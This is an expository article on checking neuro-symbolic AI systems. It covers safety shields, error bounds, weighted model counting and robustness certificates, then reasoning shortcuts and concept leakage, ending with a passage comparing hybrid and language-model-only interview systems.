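A shield is a symbolic checker that tests actions rather than estimates and blocks those that break the rules. To build one, engineers need a specification and a model of how the world responds to each action. From these they compute the states in which at least one safe course of action remains, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. Checking only one step ahead for a collision would not be enough, because by the time a collision is one step away, a car may be going too fast to stop.

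Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and chooses an action every half second. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, and covers another 5 metres before its next decision, so the shield must block "drive on" whenever a pedestrian is less than 15 metres ahead. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 20 metres to stop, so the limit should be 25 metres. A shield proved correct for dry roads would let the car drive on with the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and the car would hit them.

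The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about the road would be false, just as an assumption about perception is false whenever the network misses a pedestrian. Marra and colleagues note that uncertainty about such assumptions may require probabilistic guarantees, and that looking further ahead can make the computation much harder. They add that a shield can also work during training, when a system learning by trial and error would otherwise try dangerous actions.

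### How errors add up

Since networks make mistakes, engineers usually have to replace "always meets assumption A" with an error rate. A simple example is a system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, trained a network for this task that reads 98% of single digits correctly. If its errors are independent, the probability that it reads five digits correctly is

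0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

The union bound gives nearly the same answer without assuming independence. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For five digits this is 5 × 2% = 10%, so the network reads all five correctly at least 90% of the time. The bound covers the worst case, in which no two errors occur together. If the errors always occurred together, only 2% of the sums would contain a misread digit. The total is correct at least as often as all the digits are read correctly, because two misread digits sometimes cancel out.

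The union bound becomes useless for long chains. For 50 digits, it shows only that the failure rate is at most 100%, while assuming independent errors gives 64%. Both calculations assume that the error rate stays the same in use, and this assumption is often a bigger problem than independence.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found a large change of this kind in TaxiNet. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They replaced the network with two tables, one for each kind of light, listing how often the network gave each estimate in each true position. Each table, combined with the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion, gives a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

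They then divided a journey into stretches of 20 time steps. If the first stretch fails with probability at most ε₁ and the second with probability at most ε₂, the probability that the whole journey fails is at most

1 − (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂)

This holds only if the aircraft finishes the first stretch in a condition that the bound for the second stretch covers, so it is assume-guarantee reasoning with probabilities. A bound of 1% per stretch grows to about 63% over 100 stretches.

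For an aircraft that almost certainly starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, the worst-case failure rate was 3% over two bright stretches, 32% over a bright stretch followed by a dark one, and 55% over two dark ones. A single table for all the images gave 31%, which is about ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones. Even a perfect measurement of the network's average accuracy would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate of the system's failure rate in either kind of light.

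Dividing the journey also saved time. Watson and colleagues calculated the results for the separate stretches in 80 seconds and could then combine them in any order, whereas a standard tool took 482 seconds for one journey of 64 stretches. But the model draws a new error at every time step, based only on the aircraft's position and the light, so the real failure rate could be higher than calculated if an oil stain misled the network for ten images in a row.

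### The probability that a rule holds

Probabilistic symbolic modules need a way to get from the network's probabilities to the probability of a conclusion. Many use **weighted model counting**. The method goes through every combination of true and false for the variables and keeps those that satisfy the rule, which logicians call its models. It multiplies the probabilities within each model and adds up the results:

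P(rule holds) = sum over all models of (product of the probabilities of the values in that model)

In the driving example of Manginas and colleagues, two networks receive the same dashcam image. One detects whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front. The other chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The symbolic module contains two rules:

- If there is a red light or a car in front, then brake.
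- Accelerate if and only if the car does not brake.

Suppose the networks give 0.6 for "red light", 0.8 for "car in front", 0.7 for "brake" and 0.3 for "accelerate". The rules hold if the car brakes, whatever is on the road, or if it accelerates with no red light and no car in front. The probability that they hold is therefore

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724

This calculation assumes that braking and accelerating are mutually exclusive, so that 0.7 and 0.3 are the probabilities of the two outcomes of one choice. The general formula in the paper instead treats every variable as independent. It would multiply the probability of braking by another 0.7 for "not accelerate", and the probability of accelerating by another 0.3 for "not brake":

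0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4972

The first answer is correct for this system because the last layer of the action network forces its two outputs to add up to 1. The test that Manginas and colleagues use requires a probability above 0.5, so an engineer who connected two correct modules using the wrong convention would get the opposite verdict.

Even 0.724 depends on the assumption that the red light, the car in front and the choice of action are independent of each other. Without that assumption, the same four numbers are compatible with any probability from 0.7 to 0.9.

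### From intervals to a guarantee

The same example shows how engineers can check a system against small changes in its input. A slightly altered image gives slightly different probabilities, and a verifier for neural networks can compute an interval that contains all of them. Suppose the intervals are 0.5 to 0.7 for "red light", 0.7 to 0.9 for "car in front" and 0.6 to 0.8 for "brake". The rules are least likely to hold when the car is least likely to brake and the hazards are most likely, and most likely to hold in the opposite case:

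lowest: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612

highest: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.83

The probability stays above 0.5 throughout, so no change of this size can reverse the verdict.

A faster method carries the intervals through the formula one operation at a time. It treats "accelerate" as a separate interval from 0.2 to 0.4, without requiring that "accelerate" and "brake" add up to 1. The result is 0.606 to 0.86. This wider interval still contains every possible value, so the guarantee is sound, but the method could fail to prove something true when the system only narrowly meets the requirement.

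It is obvious in this example, but not in general, which end of each interval gives the lowest result, so an exact method may have to try every combination of ends. There are 8 combinations for three variables and more than a billion for 30. Each combination also requires a weighted model count, which is itself hard to compute. Manginas and colleagues show that finding exact bounds from the logical formula is NP^#P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solved by searching through many candidates with the help of a procedure that counts solutions. No known method finds exact bounds quickly in all cases.

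Engineers can compile the rules in advance into a circuit that contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications. They then don't have to solve a counting problem for every image, although the search through combinations remains. Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the rules.

In their practical method, Manginas and colleagues largely ignore the boundary between the modules. They attach the circuit to the end of the network as if it were a few more layers, and give the combined computation graph to an existing verifier for neural networks, which carries intervals through it from the image to the final answer. The system was easier to check because its rules could be written as simple arithmetic, which the verifier could already handle, and not because of the division into modules in itself.

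They compared this with a method that analyzes the network and the rules separately, using intervals for the network and then an exact solver for the rules. Both methods estimated the share of test cases in which the system is robust, meaning its answer stays correct however the pixels change within a given limit. The table shows the results for a limit of 0.001 per pixel. The last column is calculated from the two-digit result, assuming each digit is robust independently of the others.

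| Number of digits | Combined graph | Exact solver for the rules | Expected from the two-digit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% | – |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% | 78.1% |

The exact figures are close to the expected ones, so nearly all of the decline comes from having more digits that can go wrong. The faster method loses another 1.6 percentage points at five digits because its intervals become too wide, a small loss given the time it saves. With a limit of 0.01 and five digits, the exact solver finished no cases in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the faster method used one.

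The driving results are much weaker. The researchers selected 3,143 frames from real dashcam videos and trained the detector and the action network to accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%. They could verify 96.8% of the test cases for changes of up to 0.00001 per pixel, 82.6% for 0.0001, 6.2% for 0.0005 and none for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The method could not rule out that such a tiny change would mislead the car, but this does not show that it would. Manginas and colleagues suggest training the networks to be easier to verify, which would probably help.

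The verification is also limited because its rules compare one network's output with another's, not with actual road conditions. If the detector misses a red light and the action network accelerates, the rules are satisfied. A perfect score would show that small changes to the image do not make the two networks contradict each other, but the car could still drive through red lights.

### Whether extra knowledge makes a system harder to fool

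These examples tested whether a system obeyed given rules. Other researchers have tried to prove that adding rules makes a system more robust. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, studied systems in which several networks feed a probabilistic reasoner. If an attacker's change to the image can shift each network's output only by a limited amount, and shifts of that size can change the reasoner's answer only by a limited amount, then the two limits together bound how much the attacker can change the system's answer. This is assume-guarantee reasoning again, but here the reasoner is the module that is hard to verify. Yang and colleagues proved that checking its robustness is at least as hard as counting solutions, so adding a symbolic module can add a verification problem.

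They tested the approach on photographs of 18 kinds of primate. They used 25 networks, some for single species and some for groups such as apes, with rules stating which species belong to which groups and which categories exclude each other. For one strength of attack, they could guarantee a correct answer in 88% of cases when the attacker reached 10% of the networks, compared with 57% for a single network without rules. When the attacker reached half of the networks, the figures were 62% and 57%. The 10% case assumes a very restricted attacker, because all the networks receive the same photograph, so altering it would normally affect them all.

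Yang and colleagues did attack every network in a second test, in which the system extracted share prices from news articles. The rules required the extracted prices to agree with the reported rise or fall. Even without an attack, the rules raised accuracy from 91% to 100%. Under a strong attack, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer in 59% of cases with the rules and 38% without them. The attacks changed the networks' confidence scores directly rather than the articles, so the result is mainly about the reasoner.

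Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, proved when such knowledge is certain to help. Their system has a main network that recognises road signs and a set of helper models that recognise features such as shapes and words. Some rules support a conclusion, such as "if the sign contains the word STOP, it is a stop sign". Others can count against one, such as "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon". In the simplest version of the theorem, there are n helpers of each kind, which all point to the right answer with probability α when they should, and to the wrong answer with probability ε. The accuracy of the combined system is then at least

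1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

Accuracy here is an average over normal and attacked images, weighted by how common each is. The theorem assumes that images with and without the sign are equally common, and that the main network is always right on normal images and always wrong on attacked ones. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, five helpers of each kind guarantee an accuracy of about 92%, and ten of each kind guarantee over 99%. Many mediocre helpers can therefore make up for a main network that is wrong on every attacked image.

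The theorem depends on the models' errors being independent, given the true sign and whether someone has attacked the image. Snow could violate this assumption by hiding both a sign's shape and its lettering. Ten copies of the same shape detector would also violate it, and would be no better than one. The union bound cannot replace the assumption because it limits how often at least one module fails, while the theorem requires a limit on how often most of them fail together.

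An attack with stickers on stop signs reduced the main network's accuracy to 5%. Adding the helpers and rules raised it to 87.5%, and accuracy on normal images stayed at 100%. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the test used only about 40 images. Against the most severe of the attacks that slightly altered every pixel, accuracy rose from 4% to 26%. When attackers had full access to a model, they targeted the main network and not the helpers. Gürel and colleagues also ran tests in which the attackers imitated the whole system, but an attacker with full access to every module would be harder to defend against.

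*COLEP*, a follow-up by Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), addresses systems that output a set of possible labels rather than a single one. The designers choose how often the set must contain the correct label, for example 90% of the time. Kang and colleagues proved that rules raise both the accuracy and the guaranteed frequency under attack above those of a single model, as long as the helper models are more than trivially useful.

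One of their examples shows how the correction works. An attacker alters a speed limit sign so that the main network gives 0.9 for "stop sign", but the shape detector still gives 0 for "octagon". The rule that stop signs are octagons has a weight w, and the corrected probability of a stop sign is

0.9 / (0.1 × e^w + 0.9)

For w = 2 this is 0.55, so the system still makes the mistake. For w = 3 it is 0.31, so the system avoids it. But if the sign really is a stop sign and the shape detector is wrong, the same formula with a larger weight makes the system reject a correct answer. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on which module is more reliable.

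These theorems support adding sources of evidence that fail in different ways more than they support symbolic reasoning itself. In the simplest version of the theorem by Gürel and colleagues, the system takes a majority vote, and a neural network given the same helpers' outputs might combine them equally well. The main comparisons in all three papers are with single models, so they do not settle whether it would.

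### Explanations built module by module

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar argument to explanations. It defines an explanation as a set of input features, none of them superfluous, such that the output stays the same as long as these features keep their values, whatever happens to the others. For an image classifier, the features are pixels.

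Their method works backwards from the end of the system. In one task, a network reads two binary numbers from images of handwritten digits, and a symbolic program decides whether the first is greater than the second. Suppose the numbers are 000 and 101, so the answer is no. The method first explains the symbolic step by finding that the first digit of each number is enough to determine the answer, because a number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. It then looks for the pixels that make the network read those two digits as 0 and 1, and ignores the other four images. If these pixels stay the same, so do the network's two readings and the answer.

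Paul and colleagues proved that if the explanation of each step contains nothing superfluous, neither does the combined explanation. The proof requires the network to process each input separately, as it does with the digits. The stopping-car example doesn't meet this condition, because both of its concepts come from the same camera image. Joining the two explanations would still give a sufficient set of pixels, but some of them might be unnecessary.

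The researchers tested the method on comparing binary numbers, recognising patterns in strings of digits, and finding the shortest path through a maze with ghosts in it. The formal explanations contained about 16% of the pixels on average and took between 50 seconds and 8 minutes to compute. The researchers could not compute formal explanations for purely neural systems of similar accuracy, because the networks were too large for the verifier.

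The researchers therefore also used SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributes to an output but gives no guarantee. Using the same tool on both kinds of system made the comparison fairer. When they applied SHAP to the hybrid step by step, the explanations contained about 18% of the pixels, compared with about 60% for the purely neural systems. In the maze task, the explanations took about 1 second instead of more than 5 minutes.

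The hybrid's structure helped only when the explanation method used it. When the researchers applied SHAP to the whole hybrid as if it were a black box, each explanation for the maze task took nearly 21 hours. The explanations contained only about 5% of the pixels, but these were scattered over all the cells of the maze and, in the researchers' judgement, made no sense. The step-by-step method first used the rules of the maze to reduce the 25 cells to four or five relevant ones. It also benefited from a much smaller network, which only had to recognise what was in a single cell.

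A formal explanation is faithful in the sense that it is provably sufficient for the output, but it doesn't show how the network gets from the pixels to the digit. The method removes pixels one at a time and keeps those needed to guarantee the output, so a different order can give a different explanation with the same guarantee. If it starts at the top of an image, the explanation tends to lie near the bottom. Paul and colleagues removed dark pixels and those near the edges first because this gave explanations that looked better to people.

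## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

The proofs and explanations described so far do not test whether the network's concepts match their names. The method of Paul and colleagues, for instance, would work just as well on a network that reads every 7 as a 0. But transparency and explainability depend on that match. An engineer who reads "red light 0.7" at an interface learns something about the street only if that value tends to be high when there is a red light and low when there isn't. A mismatch is possible because designers choose the names of the concepts, while training determines what the network's outputs respond to.

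### From a car to an ambulance

Suppose the designers of the stopping car train it on camera images labelled only "stop" or "go". This is common because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. In one image, a pedestrian is crossing in front of a green light, and the network outputs "red light". The rule turns this into "stop", which matches the label, so training does not correct the mistake, and the car can keep making it and still get a perfect score.

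*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of reasoning shortcut and shows what can happen when someone reuses the concepts. In its example, engineers install the same network in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on, even though its new rule is correct and the symbolic module applies it correctly.

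How much a shortcut matters depends on what people use the concepts for. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shortcut does no harm if nobody reuses or reads the concepts, because the labels remain just as accurate and still comply with the rules. In the paper's example, a learning agent has to fetch a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door. It can do this perfectly even if it confuses the two objects, since it needs both, but it might fail at a later task that requires only the gem. Explanations, however, are affected immediately, since the car would display "stopping for red light" in front of a green one.

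### Why several meanings can be equally good

The mathematical account treats the system as two functions. The learned module f turns an image into concept values c, and the symbolic module β turns the concept values into a label y. Training adjusts f to minimise the label loss:

loss = −log P(y), where P(y) = the sum of P(c) over all c with β(c) = y

For the label "stop", the sum includes the probabilities of three combinations of concept values: a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both together. The loss is zero when these probabilities add up to 1, however they are divided among the three. A network that assigns probability 1 to "red light alone" therefore has the same zero loss as one that assigns probability 1 to "pedestrian alone".

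Let g stand for the true concept values in a scene, and let α be the map from the true values to the values that the network outputs. A map is optimal if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The correct map, which leaves every value unchanged, is always optimal. All other optimal maps are reasoning shortcuts.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) counts the optimal maps when the training data cover every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map. If n combinations lead to the same label, the network can map each of them to any of the n, which gives n^n possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all labels.

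In the car, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 optimal maps, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In an ambulance on an emergency call, 15 of the 27 maps would make it drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian. Another 8 would only make it stop needlessly at some red lights, and the remaining 4 would always produce the right command. These are counts of the maps that training could produce, and they do not show how often it produces each one.

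Some tasks have far fewer shortcuts. In one that Marra and colleagues describe, a network learns to read three images of handwritten digits. It is given no labels for the digits, only the rule that the first plus the second equals the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

We can find the other solutions by writing α(n) for the network's reading of the digit n. Because 0 + 0 = 0, α(0) must be 0. Because 1 + 1 = 2, α(2) must be twice α(1), and by the same reasoning α(9) must be nine times α(1). No digit is greater than 9, so α(1) is either 0 or 1. The only two solutions are therefore reading every digit as 0 and reading every digit correctly, and a labelled image of a 1 could be enough to decide between them. If the training data contained no digit above 4, doubling every digit would also work.

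In the better-known version of the task, the training data give the total as a number. This rules out shortcuts if the same network reads each digit separately and the data include pairs of equal digits. For instance, two 4s add up to 8, so the network must read a 4 as 4. A single example can still be ambiguous. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a total of 10, which nine different pairs of digits produce.

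### Why more data of the same kind need not help

If a map gives the right label for every combination of concepts, it also gives the right label for every new image of those combinations. More pictures of pedestrians labelled "stop" would therefore not correct a car that classifies pedestrians as red lights, even if the supply of pictures were unlimited and every label were correct.

Training on new combinations can help if the original data were too narrow. In an example from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, the training data consist of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both totals right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. To get all the totals right, the network must now read the 5 as 5, so it must also read the 4 as 4 and the 3 as 3, and therefore the 2 as 2. For the car, new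 combinations can't help as long as the labels are only "stop" and "go", because all 27 maps give the same label for each of the four possible scenes.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether training on every combination of concepts is enough in practice to prevent shortcuts. They trained three kinds of hybrid system this way: DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, and networks with a semantic loss, a probabilistic penalty for breaking the rules. They kept 30 runs of each that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On digit addition, between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut. No runs learned one when the researchers made the systems process each digit separately.

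A second task was to find the parity of three bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. All the runs learned shortcuts, and separate processing again removed them. But this safeguard depends on the task. With two bits, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would still get every parity right.

The 2026 overview reports a theorem by Wang and colleagues that relates errors in reading objects to errors in the final answer, for tasks in which one network reads each object separately. In digit addition, the share of misread digits is at most on the order of the square root of the share of wrong totals. The square root appears because a network that misreads a tenth of the 4s as 5s misreads both digits in only a hundredth of the pairs of 4s. A system that gets 1% of totals wrong could therefore misread roughly 10% of the digits.

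### Label accuracy and concept accuracy

Labels do not reveal shortcuts, so researchers also have to test the concepts. In another of their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. All the systems processed the digits separately. The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, where it had to use 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear, to predict which of four actions were possible. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs. These scores account for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 100.

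| Task | System | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding digits | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Adding digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Random guessing would score about 10 on the digits, so the scores near zero suggest that the network consistently misreads them. For example, a network can read a 4 as a 5 and an 8 as a 7 and still get the correct total of 12.

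The driving result is less extreme and harder to interpret. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score by about 21 points, which roughly measures the damage from training on the actions alone. Much of the remaining shortfall probably has other causes, such as poor labels for concepts involved in turning left. Adding the labels also lowered the action score by about 3 points, so a designer who compared the two versions only on their actions would have picked the one with the worse concepts.

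Researchers have since built tools for finding shortcuts. The 2024 benchmark collection rsbench includes a program that estimates, before anyone trains a network, how many shortcuts a task has. It also measures collapse, the extent to which a network merges different concepts into one, but this measure does not detect a network that swaps two concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether the intended map is the only one that satisfies the rules.

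Counting can be misleading. According to *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026), the published definition does not directly fit benchmarks that mix different kinds of concept, and different ways of adapting it give different results. Measuring concept accuracy directly is safer where the concepts have labels. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) does this, comparing its system with seven others mainly by their accuracy on single digits.

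### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, and the three-bit parity task shows how many labels this can take. Four combinations of bits lead to each parity, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 optimal maps. Each labelled combination removes one free choice. A reconstruction loss, which requires a second network to redraw the input from the concepts, also reduces the number of optimal maps. The table applies the formulas of Marconato and colleagues to different numbers of labels, divided equally between the two parities.

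| Labelled combinations out of 8 | Optimal maps | Optimal maps with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. With 21 concepts, as in the driving task, there are more than two million, although the rules exclude many. Labelling one or a few typical images of each concept takes much less work, and in theory it is enough if the network represents images of the same concept similarly, and differently from other images. Designers can also get labels from a model trained on images and text, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that such models can misidentify even basic visual concepts.

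Reconstruction prevents a network from merging concepts, because a second network could not redraw a 7 if all it received was "0". The first network can still swap concepts, because the second can redraw a pedestrian from "red light" if that label always means a pedestrian. In the even-and-odd experiment, reconstruction alone left all the concept scores at 0.1 or below. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw a pedestrian separately from the background.

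Training on several tasks further restricts what the symbols can mean. If the car learned from both the ordinary rule and the ambulance's emergency rule, only 4 of the 27 maps would remain, and all four label pedestrians correctly. Marconato and colleagues tested this remedy in 2023 on a small set of digit pairs. Concept scores were 0 for systems that learned only to add, 38 to 78 for systems that learned only to multiply, and 98 to 100 for systems that learned both.

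The choice of tasks matters. In the earlier examples, a model that learns both the sum and whether the first digit is greater than the second can still read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1. If it learns the sum and the product instead, it can still read each 4 as a 5 and each 5 as a 4. Learning all three tasks allows only the correct reading of these examples, but requires three sets of labels.

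Sometimes an extra rule is enough. If the car's designers add a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once, a network that reports a pedestrian as a red light will break it whenever the pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports that adding background knowledge improved results only where it resolved an ambiguity left by the labels.

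No remedy has worked everywhere. On the even and odd digits, DeepProbLog reached a concept score of 96 when the researchers combined concept labels, reconstruction and a loss that encourages a network to use all its concepts. With the same combination, the semantic loss method reached only 47. The 2026 overview lists ten remedies. Researchers have tried four of them on the driving scenes, and none of the four removed all the shortcuts.

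Ensembles make the shortcuts visible without removing them. One method, bears, trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, and encourages them to fit the labels using different concepts. For a pedestrian at a green light, one network may output "pedestrian" and another "red light", while both output "green light". The averages are then 0.5 for "pedestrian", 0.5 for "red light" and 1 for "green light", so a user can see which concepts are doubtful. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

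The symbolic module must not treat these averages as independent probabilities, because it would then calculate the probability of a reason to stop as 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although each network gives a probability of 1 that the car should stop. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains one network instead of many. The network fills in the concepts step by step, so later values can depend on earlier ones. Both methods also help designers decide which concepts to label next, which reduces the cost of labelling.

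### Concept scores that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models use concept labels from the start. One network predicts concepts such as "black wings" from an image, and a second, often very simple network uses the concept scores to predict a label, such as the bird's species. The second network usually learns its rules from data, so many of these models have no symbolic module in the strict sense. But the interface is the same kind as the car's, so tests of it are relevant to hybrid systems. Learning the rules as well as the concepts also adds the risk that wrong concepts and wrong rules can together produce the right labels.

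Concept scores can be accurate and still contain more information than their names suggest, which is called leakage. Suppose that two species both have black wings. The first network might output 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for the other, and the second network could then use the "black wings" score to tell them apart, even though the concept is equally true of both. Anyone who rounds the scores would see "black wings" in both cases and find no reason for the different answers. The extra information can be about the label, as in this example, or about other concepts.

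Leakage occurs mainly when the named concepts are not enough to determine the label, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as typical in real applications. One way to detect leakage is to compare a model's accuracy with the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which the model exceeds that limit. If the true concepts allow 80% and the model scores 88%, the extra 8 points must come from something the names do not describe.

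Other measures of leakage estimate how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores on one such measure for four designs, each from a single training run. The standard design scored 0.052, two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108, and an energy-based design scored 0.002. The energy-based design predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its low score does not make it the most transparent of the four. A model can do very well on a leakage test even when its concepts play no part in its answers.

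Designers can prevent this kind of leakage by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, but this lowers accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the loss is often too great and that some leakage is benign. It compares two models on bird photographs with labels for only 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while one that could also use 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well.

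Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which inputs mattered most for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their top five inputs, while two versions of the model with little leakage shared 4.5. The overlap depended on a training loss that rewards right answers when the model receives the true values of all the concepts. Without that loss, only 2.0 of the top five matched.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly. The model's explanation is still incomplete, and the accuracy gap of about 26 points roughly indicates how much it leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more while making many more mistakes. That is a fair reason to prefer the leaky model, but it does not help a user who needs to know the full basis of a particular answer.

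### Correcting a concept by hand

If concepts mean what their names say, a person who corrects a wrong concept value should get a better output. Correction is therefore a test as well as a useful feature. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also describes the reverse test, in which researchers enter wrong values to see whether the answers get worse.

Corrections can do harm even in the stopping car. Suppose a pedestrian is in front of a green light, and the network outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.1 for "pedestrian", so the car stops. A safety operator sees that the light is green and changes the 0.9 to 0. The correction is right, but it removes one of two errors that had cancelled out. The probability of a reason to stop falls from 0.91 to 0.1, and the car drives towards the pedestrian.

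Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied this problem in leaky models, where the unnamed values stay the same when someone corrects a concept. They proved that corrections can make the output worse by any amount, even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting the two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already noted that such conditions could not be enough, because the result also depends on how the second network uses the concepts.

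They then tested models on photographs of 200 bird species. They chose 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained models on each set, and simulated corrections in 512 random orders. In models without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average prediction error. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training loss, correcting all of them reduced it slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than it had been before any corrections. A new loss that penalises harmful steps during training lowered this share to 51.4%.

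The harm was frequent but small. At the worst stage, the label loss was on average 0.0054 higher than without corrections, and the new loss reduced this increase to 0.0004. All three kinds of model identified about 78% of the birds. The corrections were made in random order, but a person would probably start with the most obvious mistakes. Harm was more common when the named concepts left out more of the information the model needed.

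*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that models with less leakage respond more predictably to corrections. Its models, which include a penalty for extra information, became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more concepts. Models with rounded scores also reached high accuracy eventually, but they started much lower and improved slowly over the first few corrections. This is a serious drawback in practice, because few people have time to check dozens of concepts for every image.

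### What correct symbols leave unexplained

Suppose all these remedies succeed, and the car's network outputs "pedestrian" exactly when there is a pedestrian. Marra and colleagues would then regard the system as interpretable by design, as long as its symbolic reasoning is simple enough to follow. They conclude that even then, its explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols.

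The omission matters when conditions change. A network might recognise pedestrians partly by the stripes of the crossing. On test images from city crossings, its concept accuracy would be excellent, and the message "stopping for pedestrian" would be true every time. A passenger could not tell from the message that the car might miss someone crossing an unmarked country road. This worry is realistic, since Espinosa Zarlenga cites a 2021 study of concept bottleneck models in which networks predicted concepts accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the image.

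Marra and colleagues suggest explaining the network's part of the decision by studying its internal computation, for instance by identifying the circuits that produce a symbol. Engineers can use the same methods on a network without a symbolic module. A hybrid system gives them a named output to start from, but they still have to examine the network's internal computation to find out what the name refers to.

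## Controlled comparisons of hybrid and purely learned systems

Correct concepts and proofs about modules are of little use if the whole system makes more mistakes than a simpler one. The most direct way to check is to give a hybrid and a purely learned system the same task. For a fair test, both should use the same model, information and computing budget. It also matters who built the two systems, because a hybrid's developers usually put more work into it than into the system they compare it with.

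Most of the recent comparisons use language models. The purely learned system typically gets the rules as text in its prompt and applies them itself. In the hybrid system, the rules run as a program, and the language model mainly reads and writes text.

### Interviews with many rules

Handschuh and colleagues compared a hybrid system with a purely learned one on invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, and fixed the designs and criteria before the runs. In the hybrid, rules select the next question and a language model phrases it. Another call to a language model classifies the reply as answered, not answered or unclear, and the rules use this classification to continue the interview or reach a decision. In the purely learned version, the model applies the same rules itself during the conversation.

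The hybrid made the right decision in all 770 runs. The model on its own got at least 58 of 60 decisions right at each length up to 48 questions, but only 39 of 60 with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of its 50 errors at these two lengths, 45 were unsafe. A constant error rate per question would not explain so sudden a drop, since 58 of 60 right decisions at 48 questions would imply about 57 of 60 at 64.

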